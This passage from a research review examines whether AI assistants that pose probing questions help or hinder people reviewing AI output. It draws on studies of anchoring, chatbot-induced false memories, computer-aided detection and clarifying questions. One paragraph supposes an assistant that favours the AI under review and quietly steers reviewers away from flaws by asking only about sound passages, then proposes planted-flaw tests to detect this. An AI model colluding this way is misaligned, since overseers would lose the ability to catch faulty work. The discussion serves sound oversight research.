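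People with questions did no better than people without them when GPT-4 was wrong, and their confidence in its answer rose less when it was right. The questions seem to have made people doubt right answers without helping them reject wrong ones.

Poor questions are one possible reason. Experts examined the 72 questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that 28 would probably lead a non-expert in a useful direction. They thought the same of about half the questions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

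However, all 12 problems had at least one useful question. Picking two of the six questions at random would have yielded at least one useful question for about 63% of the problems on average, so poor quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Recchia and colleagues also suggest that the questions may have split people's attention, and that the subject matter may have been too hard to master in 20 minutes. The same model wrote both the answers and the questions, so the questions may not have covered points the model had misunderstood.

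Doing research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The experimenters attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's beliefs. They think participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any claim in it.

Confirming a claim should raise confidence only if the claim is more likely to be true when the answer is right. Suppose a claim is true in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A reviewer who is 75% sure of the answer and confirms the claim should then be

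0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 76%

sure. Two of GPT-4's six questions about the funeral sentence concerned phrases that appeared in both translations. Answering them could not show which translation was better, but finding that GPT-4 had understood those phrases might still have made people trust its choice.

Confirmation bias may not explain all of the increase. Some questions may have been misleading in themselves, so that even someone who hadn't seen GPT-4's answer would have found more support online for the wrong option. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing that answer and were right 73% of the time. This shows that GPT-4's answers did little to improve overall accuracy, but ten people are too few to show which questions would have misled people even without GPT-4's answer.

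### What carries over to questions

The benefit of selected quotations suggests that an AI can help people by choosing what they look at without telling them what to conclude. A probing question also directs the reviewer's attention but leaves the reviewer to find the evidence. Google DeepMind's raters were shown the relevant quotation, while Recchia's participants had to search for a Lojban dictionary. An assistant could do both by asking "Which steel arches had opened by March 1932?" and attaching a page that lists them. None of these experiments tested that combination.

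The finding that evidence is safe to show judges applies less well to questions. Google DeepMind's quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so they could contradict the AI's verdict. A question depends on how the assistant read the material, so it is less likely to expose a mistake in that reading.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes describing a check by two error rates, which can also be applied to questions. Let a be the chance that a false claim passes the check and b the chance that the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the two are unrelated and an incorrect check never reveals the flaw, a question exposes a false claim with probability

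(1 − a)(1 − b)

About 39% of GPT-4's questions about its own wrong answers were useful. If people made mistakes in 30% of their checks, a randomly chosen question would expose a wrong answer only 27% of the time. Better questions would raise the useful share, and attaching the evidence might reduce people's mistakes.

Pointing to possible flaws can also make reviewers too suspicious. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had AI models review code changes with an unverified list of requirements that might be missing. GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the faulty changes in a small test set but also 86% of the sound ones, a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.26. When the list in other tests named a part that really was missing, even a small model caught every fault. People may react differently from AI models, but Recchia's participants also became more doubtful of right answers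 when given questions.

Requiring arguments for both answers makes an AI look for weaknesses even in the answer it would have chosen itself. Most questions lack this advantage, because an assistant that asks only about its own doubts will stay silent about mistakes it hasn't noticed. Developers could instead require the assistant to ask, for each possible answer, one question that might disprove it. For the bridge sentence, the assistant would have to ask what could make "accurate" wrong even if it believed the sentence, and might then ask about longer arches.

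Withholding the assistant's verdict also cannot make a reviewer entirely neutral, because the reviewer still sees the work under review and usually knows that a capable AI produced it. Recchia's participants had no verdict from an assistant, but GPT-4's own answer still influenced them. Recchia and colleagues warn that people can be influenced even before they see an AI's answer, if they can guess what it will be.

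## When do questions mislead or burden the reviewer?

A question can influence a reviewer's judgment much as a verdict does, through its wording or the part of the work it singles out. It also takes time to answer, even when the answer isn't useful. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on estimates, eyewitnesses and medical images, and little comes from people who reviewed AI output with an assistant that asked questions.

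### Questions that contain an answer

The best-known anchoring experiment used a question as the anchor. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, and asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number. Participants then gave their own estimates. The median was 25 among people whose number was 10, and 45 among those whose number was 65. Dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the numbers gives a measure of the pull:

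(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

The estimates moved about a third as far as the numbers did, even though participants had watched the wheel produce those numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

An assistant could do the same harm by asking "Will this bug affect more than 1% of payments?" A reviewer who has just read "1%" will probably give a lower estimate than one who has read "20%". The assistant can avoid this by asking "What share of payments will this bug affect?" If a question has to include a number, researchers could show a low number to one group of reviewers and a high number to another, and calculate the same ratio.

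A single word in a question can mislead the person answering it. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Estimates averaged 40.8 miles per hour when the question used the words "smashed into" and 31.8 when it used "contacted". In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of an accident and were asked a week later whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Of the 50 who had read "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. The speed question therefore did little or no harm when it used the milder verb.

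### False memories from a chatbot's questions

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested suggestive questions from an AI. In the study, 200 people watched a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery. One group received no questions. The others answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. Each person answered either on a form, to a scripted chatbot, or to a chatbot running on GPT-4 that also commented on their replies. The table shows how many of the five false details people later remembered as real.

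| How people received the questions | Soon afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on replies | 36.4% | 36.8% |

At first, people who talked to the commenting chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as people who received no questions. Answering the questions on a form accounted for 10.8 of the 25.6 percentage points of increase. The scripted chatbot added 5.2 points, which could be chance, and the comments added another 9.6. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to confirm the false details, and it praised one participant for remembering the camera. After a week the ratio had fallen to 1.8, because people who had received no questions made more mistakes by then.

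Reviewers are in a better position than these witnesses, who could not watch the video again. The false details in the witnesses' questions were deliberate, but an assistant that misreads the work may include one by accident, as with the question that assumed Britain had repealed the Equality Bill. The results suggest that such an assistant should not comment on the reviewer's replies, since its comments could reinforce its mistake.

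*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that conversation itself may add to the risk. Its 180 participants read an article and then, in most groups, either read an AI's summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that people who talked to a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. The effect of a misleading summary was too small to distinguish from chance, though each group had only 36 people. An assistant that discusses the work with the reviewer may therefore mislead more than one that states its view once.

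AI systems also don't reliably ask open questions. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models and trained people wrote their own questions for children who had watched a staged event. The models used fewer of the open-ended prompts that experts recommend. Their individual questions often drew out correct details, but they also led to more errors about central parts of the event.

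Instructing the model how to ask questions may help. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people write statements about a robbery video with either an ordinary GPT model or one that followed a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event matched their actual recall more closely, but the sample is too small for this to be more than a hint.

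Developers can check the wording of questions automatically. *SparkMe* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model scores interview questions on whether they introduce new content, contain hidden assumptions or imply a judgment of the answer. Two AI interviewers averaged nearly 3 out of 3, and only five of their questions received the lowest score. A better test for a reviewer's assistant would be to put false assumptions into some of its questions and count how many of those assumptions reviewers accept. Neither test would detect a neutral question about the wrong part of the work.

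### What the assistant never asks about

Every question draws the reviewer's attention to one part of the work and may imply that the rest is fine. The developers who started from ChatGPT's comments mostly stayed on the lines it had mentioned. Even a neutrally worded question could have the same effect.

Experiments on breast X-rays separate the effect of pointing from the effect of explaining. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) trained students to find cancers in these images. A computer marked some images with a red box to show where to look, without giving reasons. Each student judged 1,000 images per condition, 100 of which showed a cancer. Of those 100, 60 had a box on the cancer, 20 had a box in the wrong place, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the healthy images also had a box.

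Students missed the fewest cancers when the box was in the right place and the most when there was no box. They had some reason to relax when they saw no box. With these numbers, the chance that an image contained a cancer was 26% (80/305) if it had a box and 3% (20/695) if it didn't. Reviewers can similarly infer that a flaw is unlikely when an assistant asks no question. They are usually right, but the inference makes them least careful about the flaws that the assistant has overlooked.

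An assistant's questions may also depend on factors unrelated to risk. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) examined questions that language models wrote about documents to produce training data. The questions clustered around certain passages, and formatting strongly affected which ones. If review assistants behave similarly, they may ask often about a table of figures and seldom about the plain paragraph that explains the calculations behind it.

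Shared blind spots make the problem worse. If the assistant and the AI under review are the same model, a gap in its knowledge can cause both the mistake and the assistant's failure to ask about it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether language models correct an error in their own output as readily as the same error in text from someone else. The models had an average "blind spot" of 64.5%, which means they were much less likely to correct their own errors. The paper attributes this to a failure to start checking rather than a lack of knowledge. Starting a new session and showing the assistant the work as someone else's text might therefore help with errors the model can recognise, but not with gaps in its knowledge.

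An assistant might also steer the reviewer away from a flaw, for example because it favours the AI under review, by asking sensible, neutral questions about the parts that are sound. If it gave a verdict instead, it would have to state that faulty work is correct, and someone could later show that this was false. Questions about sound passages contain nothing false, so the same behaviour is harder to prove. An organisation could test for it by planting flaws that the assistant is known to recognise and counting how often it asks about them. If the count falls when the assistant believes that a copy of itself wrote the work, the organisation has reason to distrust the assistant's choice of questions.

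### Remedies for a narrow search

Fixed questions don't depend on what the assistant has noticed. A checklist for payment code could always include "What happens if a reply gets lost?", even if the assistant sees no problem. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) proposes two aids of this kind. One is a structured form, because tired reviewers tend to write incomplete comments. The other is a guide that leads reviewers through the changes so that they don't skip files. Eight people tried the prototypes, which is enough to find design problems but not to show whether reviewers catch more bugs.

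The guide is a set of comments by the code's author. If an AI wrote the code, it would also decide where the reviewer looks, so someone else should write the guide. Fixed questions also can't cover unusual flaws, and reviewers quickly get used to them. They work best as a minimum, with the assistant's own questions added.

Another remedy is to collect questions from several models. Its value depends on how far the models' mistakes overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasters have equally large errors with a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

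n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

Questions may overlap less than forecasts do, because a model can ask a useful question without knowing the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. Choosing the three best models might therefore bring less variety than an organisation expects. Giving a single model different instructions could also add variety, since *Self-Study Reconsidered* found that this shifted the questions to different parts of a text.

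A trial with planted flaws could directly measure the benefit of using several models. If each of three models fails to ask about 30% of the flaws, and their failures are unrelated, the three together will miss only 2.7% of them (0.3³). If together they miss 20%, the second and third models have added little.

The best-supported remedy is to have the reviewer examine the work first. In Kunar's second experiment, students searched each image and gave an answer before seeing any boxes, and could then change it. They missed fewer cancers than when the boxes appeared immediately, especially when a box was in the wrong place, and did not raise more false alarms.

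However, Kunar cites eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people searched less of an image on the first pass if they knew the computer's marks would follow. They seemed to rely on the marks to catch what they missed. The first pass still appears worthwhile, because Kunar's students did better overall. To see whether reviewers become careless over time, an organisation could occasionally omit the assistant's questions without warning and compare how many planted flaws people find on the first pass.

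The help worked less well when it was optional. When the students in Kunar's study could choose whether to see the boxes, they viewed them for only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically. A reviewer who has overlooked a flaw has no particular reason to request a question about it.

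Telling reviewers how the assistant fails may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people who knew about the downsides of computer marks relied on them less and still benefited from them. A useful warning about a questioning assistant would be specific, such as "This tool rarely asks about problems that involve more than one file."

### When clarifying questions reduce scrutiny

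In one experiment, an AI's clarifying questions made people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested 180 people on everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or finding an apartment. Half answered two questions about their preferences before the AI responded, and the other half got a response immediately.

Each participant made three decisions, and two of the AI's three responses broke a stated requirement. In one decision, for example, a lock had to be in place within a week. The AI asked whether the participant wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the AI's response with the requirements on the same screen.

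| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct responses unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty responses unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake when asking for changes | 38% | 30% |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The difference in naming the mistake could be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. People who had answered questions also felt better understood but did not report more trust in the assistant.

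Signal detection measures suggest that people became more willing to accept any response, but no worse at telling good responses from bad ones. If a request for changes counts as a rejection, sensitivity (d′) was 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them, while the response criterion (c) rose from 0 to 0.38. These figures are rough because people could also request changes as a matter of taste, and those who had answered questions had less reason to, since the response already reflected their preferences.

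People who had answered questions accepted the response unchanged more often when the mistake was in a part that a question had covered (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regarded the parts they had discussed as settled. They may also have looked less critically at a recommendation that followed their own wishes. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

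Probing questions should be less risky because they come after the work is finished, the reviewer answers them by checking the work instead of stating a preference, and the AI doesn't tailor its output to the reply. Zheng and colleagues propose a question of this kind as a possible remedy. After responding, the AI could ask users to compare the response with their requirements.

A reviewer who has just confirmed the opening date of a bridge may still feel that the whole sentence is settled, much as Recchia's participants became more confident in an AI's answer whenever they confirmed part of it. Researchers could test this by planting the same kind of flaw in two passages, one with a question about something other than the flaw and one with no question. If reviewers miss the flaw more often in the passage with a question, probing questions share the weakness of clarifying ones.

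### Time, fatigue and false doubt

Even a harmless question takes time. The developers who received AI comments took longer than those who worked alone, though that difference could be due to chance. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that code changes at a company took longer to complete overall after an AI reviewer was introduced, perhaps because their authors spent time on the problems it raised. The number of human comments per change did not fall significantly. Extra time can be worthwhile if it leads to better code, so studies should measure how many serious flaws people find per hour, with and without questions.

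Most questions will not expose a flaw, because most work is sound and even good questions often miss the flaws that exist. Research on visual search suggests that people become less effective, as well as bored, when they rarely find anything. Kunar describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues varied how often an image contained the target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images had one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They seem to stop searching sooner when targets are rare, and to need more evidence before they report one. If only one question in a hundred exposes a flaw, reviewers may start to answer without really checking.

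The opposite problem is false doubt, where a question makes the reviewer reject correct work. Students in Kunar's study wrongly reported a cancer in 30% of healthy images when the boxes appeared automatically, and in 17% when they could choose whether to see them. Questions had a milder effect in Recchia's experiment, where people gained less confidence in right answers. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues report that developers at WirelessCar were also concerned about false positives in AI review. An organisation can measure false doubt only if it includes correct work in its tests and counts how often reviewers reject it.

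Remedies for false doubt can increase fatigue. If an assistant asks about every sentence, a question no longer suggests a problem, but a smaller share of its questions will concern a real flaw. In the earlier example, that share would fall from 25% to 10%. A better compromise may be to ask about suspect passages and a small random sample of those that seem sound.

De Jong warns that people may learn to respond to a familiar prompt without thinking, as they do with repeated computer warnings. They may also come to reflect only when the system prompts them, and so lose the habit that the questions should protect. Almost all experiments last a single session, so they can't show whether either happens. To find out, an organisation could plant a few flaws every month, some in work with questions and some in work without, and track both detection rates for a year. A fall in the rate with questions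 would suggest habituation, and a fall in the rate without them would suggest that people had lost some skill.

The burden also depends on the reviewer's expertise. de Jong points out that a beginner may learn from working without the AI's suggestion, while an expert who can already evaluate it may find the delay tedious. A system could adjust its questions to each person, but it would have to assess their competence, and experts may resent being treated as if they needed help. A simple alternative is to let reviewers choose how many routine questions they see but not let them turn off questions about high-risk work.

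Organisations can't assume that people who like to think hard will benefit most from questions. The evidence that they benefit more from cognitive forcing depends on the measure, and in the robbery experiment, enjoying effortful thinking did not significantly protect people from false memories. According to de Jong, an earlier experiment found that people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason independently and relied on the AI when they didn't. Questions may therefore help least when reviewers struggle to reason through a case themselves, even though these reviewers have the most to gain from independent checking.

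### When a verdict is better

A plain verdict is better than a question when the assistant's rate of missed flaws is well below the break-even point between the two. A verdict can also be better when the reviewer has no practical way to answer a question, such as when they must judge a translation from a language they can't read. In that case the reviewer adds little independent judgment, and it would be more honest to let the AI decide or to find a reviewer who knows the language.

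Verdicts also work better when time is short. Suppose a reviewer has two hours for 100 code changes, of which 10 are faulty, and the assistant recognises 9 of the 10. If reviewing a change with a verdict takes one minute, the reviewer can get through all 100. If the reviewer lets through 5% of the faults the assistant recognised and 70% of those it missed, about one faulty change gets through (0.05 × 9 + 0.70 × 1 = 1.15). Answering questions takes four minutes per change, so the reviewer can examine only 30. A random 30 would include about three faulty changes, and the other seven would go through unless the unexamined changes are held for later review.

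The assistant could instead select the 30 riskiest changes, which would probably include the nine faults it recognises. But this selection amounts to a verdict that the other 70 are safe, and the tenth fault is probably among them. The organisation could reduce this risk by reserving a few of the 30 places for changes chosen at random.

When a problem is urgent, a verdict can be better than a question, even from a less accurate assistant. If a payment system is charging customers twice, "Switch off the retry" is more useful than a question about lost replies, because the engineer can easily reverse the step if it is wrong. Questions are more useful afterwards, when the engineer has time to work out why the code failed. For decisions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting customer records, a delay of a few minutes does much less harm than a mistake.
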